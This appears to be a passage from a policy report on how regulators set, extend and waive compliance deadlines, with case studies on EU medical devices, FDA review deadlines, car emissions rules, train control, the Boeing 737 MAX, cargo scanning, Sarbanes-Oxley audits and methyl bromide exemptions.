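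- It could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device had to remain safe and keep meeting the old law.

The extension split one deadline into two. Manufacturers still had to apply by May 2024, which was within their control, but they got more time to obtain the certificate, which also depended on the notified bodies. The encryption programme had done the same on a smaller scale in 2021, when it gave more time only to vendors that already had a laboratory contract.

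#### Did the conditions bring applications forward?

Manufacturers filed fewer than 200 applications a month on average before October 2022, and at least 500 a month over the next two years. By late 2024, the Commission's surveys of notified bodies showed more than 20,000 applications, fewer than half of which had led to a certificate.

The conditions did not necessarily make manufacturers apply earlier than they would have under the original law. A manufacturer that took the May 2024 date seriously needed to apply in 2022, and the extension let it wait until May 2024. The fairer comparison is with an extension without conditions, under which many firms would probably have waited until 2026 or so and the same queue would have formed before the new date. The conditions very likely prevented that, but every manufacturer in the EU faced the same rule, so there is no comparison group.

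A manufacturer can also easily file a poor application. The contract was a better test because a notified body had to agree to take the device on, but the body could sign before examining the evidence in detail. A manufacturer could therefore meet the formal conditions and postpone the clinical studies. Whether it did the work will become clear only as the certificates fall due.

Under the rule against significant changes, a manufacturer that improved an old device could lose its extra time, so it had a reason to leave the design alone until 2027 or 2028. Manufacturers that had already paid for new certificates also had to compete for several more years with rivals that hadn't.

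In 2024 the EU gave a similar extension to laboratory tests, such as those for HIV, which are covered by a separate law. This time it staggered the application deadlines. Manufacturers of the highest-risk tests had to apply by May 2025, the next group by May 2026 and the rest by May 2027. In the 60-firm example, staggered deadlines would spread the 48 late applications over a longer period, so the auditors would waste less time.

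### When the evaluator has the deadline

A government can also try to shorten a queue by setting a deadline for the evaluators. The US Congress did this for drugs in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, after companies had complained for years about slow reviews. Companies pay fees that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide on most applications within a set time, initially twelve months for ordinary drugs and six for priority drugs. The deadline does not force the agency to approve a drug, because a refusal also meets it.

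In the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) studied whether these deadlines affected which drugs turned out to be unsafe. They first showed that, since the law took effect, approvals had bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time.

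| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs near the deadline. The intervals are wide because the FDA and manufacturers rarely withdraw drugs, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

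Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, and two colleagues challenged the data in the same journal. They said the study had put some drugs on the wrong side of the two-month line, and that the association was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result. Their objection did little to challenge the bunching of approvals.

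Difficulty could also explain the pattern, since difficult drugs take longer to review and may also be more dangerous, so they would tend to reach the deadline even if nobody rushed. But the comparison group included drugs that the agency approved after the deadline as well as long before it. If difficulty were the only cause, the drugs that took longest should have had the worst record, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

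In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more withdrawals and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had reduced discussion late in the review.

Better support comes from research that does not depend on the disputed dates. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more reports of serious harm, including hospitalisations and deaths. No law requires a decision by the end of December, so the pressure seems to come from regulators wanting to finish pending work.

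Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) found something similar among US patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. The same examiners then searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

These studies make it likely that evaluators who are short of time approve some things they would otherwise have stopped, although the size of the effect for drugs is uncertain. The risk is probably greater when a whole industry shares one date. The FDA's deadlines fall throughout the year because companies apply at different times, whereas 17,095 device certificates were due to expire within five months. If the EU had kept the date and told notified bodies to finish by then, they might have issued certificates without properly checking the devices.

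The FDA has some protection against applicants who use up its reviewers' time. If a company submits major new data late in the review, the agency can extend its deadline by three months. Since 2012, the review period for most new drugs has also started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review.

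## What happened when car makers, railways and Boeing asked for more time?

Car makers in 1972, US railways in 2015 and Boeing in 2022 said they could not build or install what the law required by its deadline. This differs from a shortage of evaluators, which can hold up a firm that has already done the work. All three got relief. The car makers and railways did the work several years late, and Congress dropped the requirement for the two aircraft Boeing was worried about. Aircraft owners who had to fit new position transmitters by January 2020 got no extension, and those who wanted to keep using busy airspace bought the equipment.

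### Cars: a limit that no car could meet

Until 1970, US law tied limits on car exhaust to what existing technology could achieve, and the technology improved slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest car makers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress set limits without waiting for the technology to meet them. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxide emissions had to fall by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year.

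A technology-forcing rule sets a limit and a date that firms can meet only with technology that has worked in experiments or pilots but isn't ready for widespread commercial use, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The regulator sets the limit and lets firms choose how to meet it. The approach suits an industry that knows more than the regulator about what is possible but has little reason to find out more or share what it knows. Its weakness is that the limit may turn out to be impossible to meet. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, said in 1970 that the Clean Air Act bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to *Clean Air Act of 1970* by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such warnings.

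Congress allowed for that risk by letting the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year. The delay had to be essential to the public interest, and the car makers had to have tried in good faith to meet the limits. An applicant also had to show that the technology was not available, and the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, must not have found that it was.

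The makers had little time. As Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible* explains, the 1975 models would go on sale in September 1974, so factories had to start tooling up early that year and engineers had to finish testing during 1973.

#### EPA refuses

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The law gave EPA 60 days to decide. The agency demanded test results from other car makers and from the companies developing catalytic converters, which are canisters in the exhaust system where a metal coating helps burn off the remaining pollutants. This gave it data on about 500 test cars, only one of which had met both limits. None had run for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to stay within them.

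William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, nonetheless refused all five requests on 12 May 1972. His staff had adjusted the results for the traces of lead expected in 1975 petrol, a replacement converter and other differences, and predicted that the makers could comply. He concluded that the makers had not proved otherwise.

An EPA official, George Allen, had explained at the hearings why the agency might prefer to refuse. If EPA granted the extra year and the technology then appeared, it probably could not reverse the decision, because too many people would have relied on it. If EPA refused and the technology did not appear, the makers could apply again and EPA could relax the limits.

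#### Which mistake is worse?

The makers sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the two mistakes. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) starts with the mistake of granting a suspension that turns out to have been unnecessary. That would mean one more year of cars built to looser limits. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that the effect on total emissions would be small, because the 1974 models were already much cleaner than older ones.

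If EPA was wrong to refuse more time, this would become clear only in 1974, as the new models came off the line. EPA could in theory then stop their sale, but the judges thought it never would, since about one American job in seven depended on car production. They expected EPA to relax the limits to whatever the slowest of the three big makers could meet.

Ford would have suffered most if EPA had relaxed the limits at the last minute. It had concentrated on the type of converter that EPA considered most effective, while General Motors had relied mainly on a different type. Ford would already have tooled up for the strict limits. Its cars would have been cleaner, but the judges expected the controls to make them drive worse, so its rivals would have had the more attractive product. Mary Ann Davidson of Oracle made much the same complaint about security certificates thirty years later. The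 court's version is more precise because it recognizes that a suspension harms the leader less if it comes before the makers commit their factories.

The judges also worried that expensive, sluggish 1975 models would lead drivers to keep their old cars, which could leave the air dirtier than a suspension would.

Because wrongly refusing more time would do more harm than wrongly granting it, the court required strong evidence for a refusal. The makers had produced real test results, so EPA had to show that its predictions were reliable. EPA assumed that emissions from Ford's cars would fall slightly as the cars aged, whereas the Academy assumed they would rise to 2.5 times their early level. For General Motors, EPA took results from engines without converters and calculated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would reduce their emissions. EPA based its forecast for three companies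 on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

The court sent the case back to EPA with a 60-day deadline rather than ordering a suspension itself. It insisted that the 1976 limits were absolute, and argued that a narrow exception in 1975 would make it easier to hold to them.

That last argument is the weakest part of the opinion. The court assumed that a suspension would cause one year of extra pollution, which was right only if the car makers believed there would be no second suspension.

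#### A suspension with a price

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year on 11 April 1973. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints his reasons, which show how much progress the industry had made in the eleven months since he refused. Of the six cars in General Motors' latest test fleet that had finished 50,000 miles, three met the 1975 limits and two nearly did. His staff now estimated, with 95% confidence, how much of each company's model range would pass.

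| Company | Share of sales that could meet the 1975 limits |
|---|---|
| General Motors | At least 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
| Chrysler | None |
| Whole industry | At least 66% |

Ruckelshaus did not think two thirds was enough to meet the basic demand for new cars, but his main reason for granting the extra year was the risk of breakdowns in production. The makers had skipped their usual trial runs to be ready for 1975, and a faulty part could have stopped assembly lines across the country. He wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from the car makers, but a company that made converter parts said the same, although it would have earned more if every car had needed one. Regulators learn about costs from the firms that want relief, and weighing their claims against evidence from a firm with the opposite interest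 is a sensible way round that problem.

The 1972 refusal was useful even though it did not last. The makers prepared as if the date would hold, and by April 1973, before they got the extra year, they had made the commitments on plants, tooling and designs needed to fit converters to all their 1975 cars.

In return for the extra time, the car makers also had to meet tighter limits. The national limits for 1975 fell to about half the 1974 level. Cars sold in California, about 10% of the national market, had to meet stricter limits that in practice required a converter. Ruckelshaus considered a single tougher national limit but rejected it because it would have forced the least advanced makers to use converters, while the leaders might have met it without them. Under the California rule, every company had to learn to mass-produce converters on part of each model line. Ford and General Motors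 had proposed something similar.

Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emissions control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Ruckelshaus wrote that he was "seriously troubled" by Chrysler's spending, but the looser limits applied to its cars too. A representative of Engelhard, a catalyst supplier, testified that Chrysler had refused to buy from the company partly because of what it had told EPA at the 1972 hearings. If that was true, suppliers risked losing customers by telling the regulator what was possible.

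EPA's staff expected the delay to do limited harm. Hydrocarbons help to form smog, and the staff predicted no measurable difference in 21 of the 26 regions that would need traffic restrictions to control it. But for carbon monoxide, they predicted no measurable difference in only 7 of 25 regions.

#### Did the rule work?

No 1974-model car sold in the United States had a catalytic converter. According to the National Research Council, 81% of 1975 models had one that burned off carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Ruckelshaus had expected that most cars outside California would not need one. General Motors fitted converters to almost all its models, largely because they let it retune its engines to use less fuel.

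Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, call this a success and contrast it with airbags. In 1970 the federal road safety agency ordered car makers to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, yet airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They attribute the difference to politics and the regulatory process rather than to the cost or complexity of the devices. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise an earlier version of the argument, in which EPA was more credible because delaying its deadlines required an act of Congress, while the road safety agency could delay its own.

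The emissions deadlines kept moving after the one-year suspension. Congress delayed them by another year in 1974, during the oil crisis, and EPA added a year in 1975 because it feared that converters would emit sulphuric acid. In August 1977 Congress delayed them again, just as car makers were about to start building 1978 models that would have been illegal.

| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile and model year under the 1970 law | Limit and model year after the 1977 law |
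|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 in 1975 | 0.41 in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 in 1975 | 3.4 in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 in 1976 | 1.0 in 1981 |

The full cuts therefore came five or six years late, and Congress also weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides. By 1977 Volvo was selling a car in California whose emissions were below the original limits for all three pollutants. It used a three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides. By the 1981 model year, 69% of new cars had three-way converters, fuel injection or both.

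Still, most of the reduction came on the original date. A 1975 car that met the national interim limits emitted about 83% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than an uncontrolled one. The law did not force the industry to meet the original limits on time, but it did force it to adopt a new device on time, which was probably worth more to public health.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box". Converters and airbags both needed car makers to work closely with suppliers, and the difficulties may have differed in ways that politics does not explain. Their companion paper, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007), uses patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. It finds that the emissions rules spurred invention and that US firms became more innovative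 relative to their foreign rivals.

Suppliers had their own reasons to prove that the limits were achievable. Johnson Matthey, a British precious metals company, developed a platinum converter and used it to rebut the car makers' claims, according to Tao, Garnsey and colleagues (2009) in *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation*. They describe the makers' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which all were safe as long as nobody complied. The suppliers made that position harder to sustain, as did EPA's hearings on whether to suspend the deadline. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, describes how the hearings produced technical knowledge for regulated firms, suppliers and consumer advocates as well as for the agency.

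### Railways: five more years for train control

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train whose driver had been texting ran past a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required railways to install positive train control by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The system tracks each train and brakes it automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a section where people are working. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had been asking for something like this since 1969.

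The railways had seven years, but they had to do more than fit equipment to locomotives. American railways run over each other's tracks, so every company's trains had to work with every other company's signals. They needed radio spectrum and thousands of new antennas, and in 2013 the Federal Communications Commission stopped them putting up antennas for about a year while it worked out how to review the sites. The Federal Railroad Administration itself estimated in 2010 that the system would cost roughly twenty times as much as the accidents it prevented, so railways saved a great deal of money by waiting.

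The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned Congress early that freight railways expected to miss the deadline, and recommended extending it. Three of four did not expect to finish until 2017 or later, according to a summary of GAO's earlier report by SMART Union, which represents rail workers. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) found that most railways still expected to be late. METRO Magazine (2015) reported that September that the share was two thirds of the railways GAO reviewed, most of them one to five years behind.

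An attempt in Congress to extend the deadline stalled in spring 2015. On 12 May an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. Investigators concluded that train control would have prevented the crash. But in the autumn the big railways announced that, rather than break the law, they would stop carrying passengers and hazardous chemicals from 1 January, including the chlorine that cities use to treat water. Congress gave in and extended the deadline at the end of October.

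#### What Congress asked for

The 2015 law moved the date to the end of 2018 for everyone, which was an extension. A railway could then get up to two more years, which was a deferral, but only if it met conditions by the end of 2018:

- It had to have all its equipment installed and its radio spectrum secured.
- It had to have trained its staff.
- It had to have the system running on part of its network, or on most of it in the case of Amtrak and the largest freight railways.

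The Federal Railroad Administration could let smaller railways meet a substitute for the last condition. Every railway also had to report its progress each quarter, which showed who was behind long before the deadline. The two-step deadline was similar to the EU's later extension for medical devices.

The conditional extensions came close to failing. In 2018 GAO estimated that 7 to 19 commuter railways might neither finish on time nor qualify for the extra years. Field tests took at least a year, and 14 commuter railways planned to start theirs with less than a year left. About three months before the deadline, the chairman of a U.S. Senate hearing said nine railways were at risk.

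Almost all of the 42 railways eventually received two more years, according to Progressive Railroading. By the end of 2019, more than three quarters were doing advanced testing or had the system working on their own tracks. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was running on all 57,536 route miles that the law covered.

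#### The cost of waiting

People died because of the delay. In December 2017 an Amtrak train near DuPont, Washington, took a 30 mph curve at nearly 80 mph and derailed, killing three passengers. The railway had installed train control there but had not switched it on, and investigators found that it would have prevented the derailment. Seven weeks later, a wrongly set switch sent an Amtrak train in Cayce, South Carolina, into a parked freight train, killing two crew members. The head of the National Transportation Safety Board said a working system could have prevented that crash too. The normal signals were off because workers were upgrading them for train control.

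These deaths don't prove that Congress was wrong to move the date. The railways could not have finished by January 2016 whatever Congress did, and sending passengers and chemicals by road would have killed some people too. But for seven years Congress demanded a result at the end and checked little on the way, which it could have avoided. After 2015 the law set milestones and required quarterly reports, and the railways, which had barely half finished the job in seven years, completed it in five more.

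### Boeing: a requirement lifted, not postponed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off a system that pushed the nose down, and the pilots had to make sense of several alarms at once. In December 2020 Congress responded with a law reforming how the FAA approves aircraft. One section barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner design after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguishes between warnings, cautions and less urgent advisories, and helps the crew decide what to deal with first.

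Boeing's other airliners and those of Airbus had such systems, but the 737, whose basic design dates from the 1960s, did not. The rule exempted the MAX 8 and 9 because they were already certified. The smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 were not, and by mid-2022 it was clear that the FAA would not finish reviewing both in time. That summer, Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not act.

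Boeing's safety argument deserves some weight. Airlines that fly several versions of the 737 use the same pilots for all of them, and a pilot who moves between two alerting systems may react more slowly in an emergency. Families of the crash victims and the union for American Airlines pilots opposed relief from the deadline, pointing out that the same reasoning would justify keeping an old cockpit for as long as Boeing sold the aircraft.

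Congress exempted the two models in a spending bill that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline. The exemption has no end date. In return, the law requires two other safety features on the whole MAX family. One uses other data to calculate the angle at which the wing meets the air, as a check on the sensors that failed in the crashes. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed alarms.

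Boeing had already agreed with European regulators to develop the first of these, so Congress partly obtained something that would have happened anyway, although it made the change binding in the United States. Airlines must refit the aircraft they already own within three years of the FAA certifying the MAX 10. At the end of 2025 the FAA had certified neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10, mainly because Boeing was still redesigning an engine de-icing system that could overheat. The refit period had therefore not started three years after the law passed, and the law set no final deadline in case certification was delayed.

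The alerting deadline was meant to make Boeing choose between modernising the 737 and replacing it. Boeing did neither and kept the orders. The harm is hard to judge, because nobody knows whether a modern alerting system would have saved either crew.

### Position broadcasts: a date that held

In May 2010 the FAA published a rule requiring aircraft in most busy US airspace to carry ADS-B Out by 1 January 2020. The equipment works out an aircraft's position by satellite and broadcasts it about once a second, so controllers can track aircraft more precisely than with radar. The rule covered airliners and private aircraft whose owners would have to pay thousands of dollars.

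By 2014 few had done so. That October the FAA met with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' groups to find out what was delaying them, and told them that the date would not change. It repeated this for the next five years. It offered some private owners a $500 rebate, and competition between manufacturers brought the price of the cheapest units below $2,000. By early 2020 about 100,000 US aircraft had the equipment.

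The FAA refused to extend the 2020 deadline, but it allowed narrow exceptions. Many airliners had satellite receivers that were not accurate enough to meet the rule all the time, and replacing them by 2020 would have been expensive. In 2015 the FAA let airlines keep these receivers until the end of 2024, as long as they fitted the transmitters by the original date and submitted a plan for upgrading the receivers. Airlines therefore still had to do most of the work on time. Owners without a transmitter could ask permission for a single flight, but the FAA warned that it would rarely grant this to anyone who asked regularly.

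Three things made it easier for the FAA to refuse more time. It had finished its own ground stations in 2014, so owners could not blame it for the delay. The equipment was on sale. Owners who did not install it could still fly legally in quieter airspace, so enforcing the deadline grounded hardly anyone.

### What separated the cases

| | Cars | Railways | 737 MAX 7 and 10 | Position broadcasts |
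|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the technology exist? | In test cars | On some lines | Yes, on other airliners | Yes, on sale |
| Had anyone else complied? | Honda and Mazda, with different engines | A few, on their own tracks | Airbus | Many owners |
| What did firms give in exchange? | Stricter interim limits, converters in California | Equipment, spectrum and training by 2018 | Two other safety features, later | Transmitters on time, for airlines that kept old receivers |
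| How late was full compliance? | Five to six years | Five years | No date | On time, except for some receivers |

Whether the technology exists matters less than it seems. Boeing could have fitted a modern alerting system, since it sold other airliners that had one. The car makers had only prototype catalytic converters in 1972, yet most of their 1975 models had converters. Missing technology is a good reason to move a deadline, but firms can also get one moved because the technology they have is expensive.

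A rival's compliance should weaken a firm's case for more time, because it shows that the rule can be met, but it weakened the American car makers' case only partly. By April 1973 every Honda that EPA had tested easily met the 1975 limits without a converter. But Ruckelshaus estimated that the American makers would need more than five years to switch to Honda's engine, and Honda could not supply the whole country in the meantime. Tao and colleagues add that letting Japanese imports take over the market would have been politically impossible. Airbus was in a similar position in 2022. Its competitor to Boeing's MAX 10 met the rule, but Congress was not willing to let Airbus take Boeing's orders. A compliant railway was no threat to the others, because commuters in New Jersey can't take a line in California instead.

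So a rival's success helps a regulator keep a deadline only if the rival can replace the firms that aren't ready and the government is willing to let it. This fits the model in which relief depends on how many firms are unready and how hard they are to replace. It also explains the FAA's success with position broadcasts, since each owner who wasn't ready was easy to do without.

The cases fit less well with Gerard and Lave's view that a date is more credible if only Congress can move it. Congress moved the car dates twice, extended the railways' deadline and exempted Boeing. The FAA kept its 2020 date, though it could have changed it without Congress through a formal rulemaking. The airbag case supports their view, and a handful of cases can't settle the question. But needing an act of Congress seems to protect a date mainly against small pressures, because Congress can act within weeks when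 a whole industry or a national champion is about to miss it.

The conditions attached to the extra time made more difference to what firms did next. Car makers and railways had to take early steps towards the original goal. A company that had mass-produced converters for California was closer to fitting them everywhere, and a railway that had installed its equipment had little to gain from further delay. Boeing had to add two features separate from the alerting system that Congress first required, so adding them brings the 737 no closer to having that system. The California condition also took effect on the day the original limits would have, so car makers never had a year in which they could do nothing.

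## Which waivers end, and which become permanent exemptions?

Most waivers begin as temporary relief, but some last far longer than others. The railways' extra time ran out in 2020 with the work done. Farmers won waivers in 2005 to keep using an ozone-destroying pesticide, but almost none remained 20 years later. By contrast, the US government has put off a 2012 deadline for scanning sea containers by two years at a time. Boeing's exemption has no end date, and Congress permanently excused small US companies from an audit rule after seven years of deferrals.

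### Six choices in designing a waiver

A lawmaker who allows waivers has to settle:

- who decides, which may be the regulator, an outside body or an official whose own organisation benefits
- what the applicant must show, such as a lack of equipment or a real attempt to comply
- whether the public can see the request, the decision and the reasons
- whether the waiver expires, and whether renewing it takes new evidence
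- what the firm must do while the waiver lasts
- whether the firm pays for it

An expiry date alone does little to ensure that a waiver ends, because the official who set the date can usually extend it. US agencies, for example, could renew their one-year deferrals for computer products.

### Containers: two years at a time

In 2007 Congress ordered that from 1 July 2012 no sea container could enter the United States unless a foreign port had scanned it with imaging equipment and radiation detectors before loading. The main fear was a smuggled nuclear weapon. The task was large. According to GAO, 611 ports shipped 9.8 million containers to the country in the 2008 fiscal year.

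The law, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security extend the date by two years for any port or ports. The Secretary can renew the extension in further two-year steps, with no limit on how many. Each time, at least two of these six conditions must exist:

- Scanning systems are not available to buy and install.
- They raise too many false alarms.
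- Ports overseas cannot buy, install or run them, for example because they lack the space.
- They do not work with existing systems.
- They would significantly slow trade.
- They do not flag suspicious cargo automatically.

The customs agency tried full scanning at six ports, then cut the trial to one. In October 2009, GAO recommended that the agency find out whether scanning everything was feasible and, if not, propose alternatives. GAO told Congress that the agency had done neither by early 2012. The department decided to extend the deadline for every port at once instead of judging each one. FreightWaves reported that officials had told GAO the conditions on trade and automatic alerts could apply everywhere.

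Janet Napolitano, then Secretary, sent Congress the formal notice on 2 May 2012. According to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, she cited the effect on trade and the lack of space at foreign ports. Two years later her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the date through 2016 and told Congress he strongly opposed the mandate. He called the chances of ever complying "highly improbable", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*.

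As a good waiver system should, the law made extensions expire and required the Secretary to give Congress 60 days' notice, supporting evidence and an account of what the department was doing to start scanning as soon as possible. But all six conditions describe the state of technology and trade, and none requires anyone to have tried to improve it, so they can stay true for decades while nobody does any work. The Secretary, who judged whether they were met, also ran the department that would have had to make the scheme work, and Johnson thought the scheme was a mistake.

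He may have been right. The department used intelligence and software to pick out the riskiest containers and scanned all of them, though they made up less than half a percent of the total, according to Physics Today's *US misses deadline for scanning of imported cargo* (2012). Congress should have repealed the mandate if that was the better policy, and the department should have worked towards full scanning if it wasn't. Renewable extensions let both avoid the choice, and the mandate was still in the Code in 2025. A 2025 Senate bill would offer AI companies two-year waivers too, although it caps the number of renewals.

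### Small companies: seven years, then for good

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having different people approve a payment and record it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year. Section 404(b) also requires the company's outside auditor to report on them, so the Act combines self-attestation with outside evaluation.

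The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, first proposed a September 2003 deadline for all companies. Large companies began complying in late 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the deadline for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million.

| When the SEC acted | Small companies' start date, for financial years ending on or after |
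|---|---|
| May 2003 | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| August 2006 (proposal) | 15 December 2007 for managers' reports, a year later for auditors' |
| 2009 | 15 June 2010 for auditors' reports |

Small companies did have to start publishing their managers' reports. The Accountant reported that auditors hoped the June 2010 date would arrive before the Senate could debate a permanent exemption. The date did arrive first, but in July 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the threshold from section 404(b), including those whose financial years had ended a few weeks earlier.

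The SEC had reasons for each delay. Much of an audit's cost is the same for companies of any size, and the rush in 2004 left auditors scarce. An electronics trade association put the cost at about 0.5% of revenue for a multibillion-dollar company and up to 3% for a small one. But the first delay also raised expectations of further delays and perhaps an exemption, according to *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008). Small companies' share prices rose when the SEC announced more time, which suggests that investors thought the audit would cost more than it was worth.

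#### Staying under the line

A company could keep its deferral by staying below $75 million, so Gao and colleagues looked for signs that companies were doing so on purpose. They compared companies below the line with companies worth up to $150 million that the audit rule already covered. The covered companies had little reason to shrink, because they could leave the rule only if their revenue and public float were below $25 million for two years in a row. The researchers then checked whether the gap between the groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the rule existed.

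They found that it had. From June 2003 to the end of 2005, companies below the line invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, and had fewer shares in outsiders' hands. These companies also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when the SEC measured their size, which would lower their share price and so their measured size. The deferral raised a company's chance of staying under the line a year later by about 8.5 percentage points, and 77% of the companies in the sample stayed under.

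*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022), however, finds no effect on real investment. Companies clustered just below $75 million and two other regulatory thresholds, but they did so mainly by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations. The study covers a much longer period, so both findings could be right. Replacing shares with debt does much less harm to the public than cancelling a factory.

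The clustering was also modest. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected the public float that companies reported each year from 1993 to 2015. After 2002, he found 151 more reports between $66 million and $75 million than the roughly 1,121 expected. There was no excess before the Act. Nearly all of it came in 2003–2009, and it almost disappeared in 2010–2015.

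That timing is odd, because the clustering should have grown once Congress made the exemption permanent and companies could avoid the audit for good by staying small. The most likely explanation is that the audit had become cheaper. A 2011 SEC staff study found that costs had fallen significantly since regulators replaced the auditing standard in 2007. If so, the deferrals helped small companies by sparing them the expensive early years, but the case for a permanent exemption was weaker in 2010 than in 2004. Dharmapala warns that companies may also have stopped clustering because holding their size down was costly.

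#### The exemption grows

In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies from the auditor's report for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million. In May 2026 it proposed requiring the report only from companies that had been listed for at least five years and had a public float of at least $2 billion. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) estimates that this would cover about 19% of companies, which account for most of the market's value. In 2024 the rule covered at most 48% of companies.

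Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that Congress meant the relief for new companies to be a temporary "on-ramp", and that the proposal would make limited disclosure the permanent default for about 81% of companies. The SEC wants to stop the decline in the number of public companies, which fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The evidence that regulation caused the decline is weak. Ewens and colleagues estimate that removing all the regulatory costs they measured would reverse only 7.4% of the drop in companies' likelihood of going public since 2000.

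### Methyl bromide: waivers that shrank

Farmers pump methyl bromide gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The gas also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, industrial countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. A separate provision allowed "critical-use exemptions", which waived the ban for a stated amount, usually for a single year.

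U.S. growers who wanted a critical use exemption for methyl bromide applied to EPA, and the government decided what to request. A committee of experts appointed under the Montreal Protocol reviewed the request, and the treaty's members voted on an amount. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* sets out the two main tests. Losing methyl bromide had to cause a significant market disruption, and there had to be no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment.

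Other conditions made the waivers harder to renew. Countries had to use up existing stocks first and run research programmes on alternatives. They were also supposed to avoid increasing consumption except in unforeseen circumstances.

The amounts below are in tonnes. The amount authorised for 2025 comes from *Decision XXXVI/8* of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and the others come from UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

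| Year | Requested | Authorised | Year | Requested | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 | 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2006 | 15,610 | 13,410 | 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2007 | 10,670 | 9,161 | 2016 | 809 | 658 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 2017 | 341 | 290 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 2018 | 299 | 244 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 | 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2022 | 44 | 44 |
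| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Exemptions rose in 2015, when the ban reached developing countries. In 2025 the only exemption went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, and Canada has promised not to ask for another.

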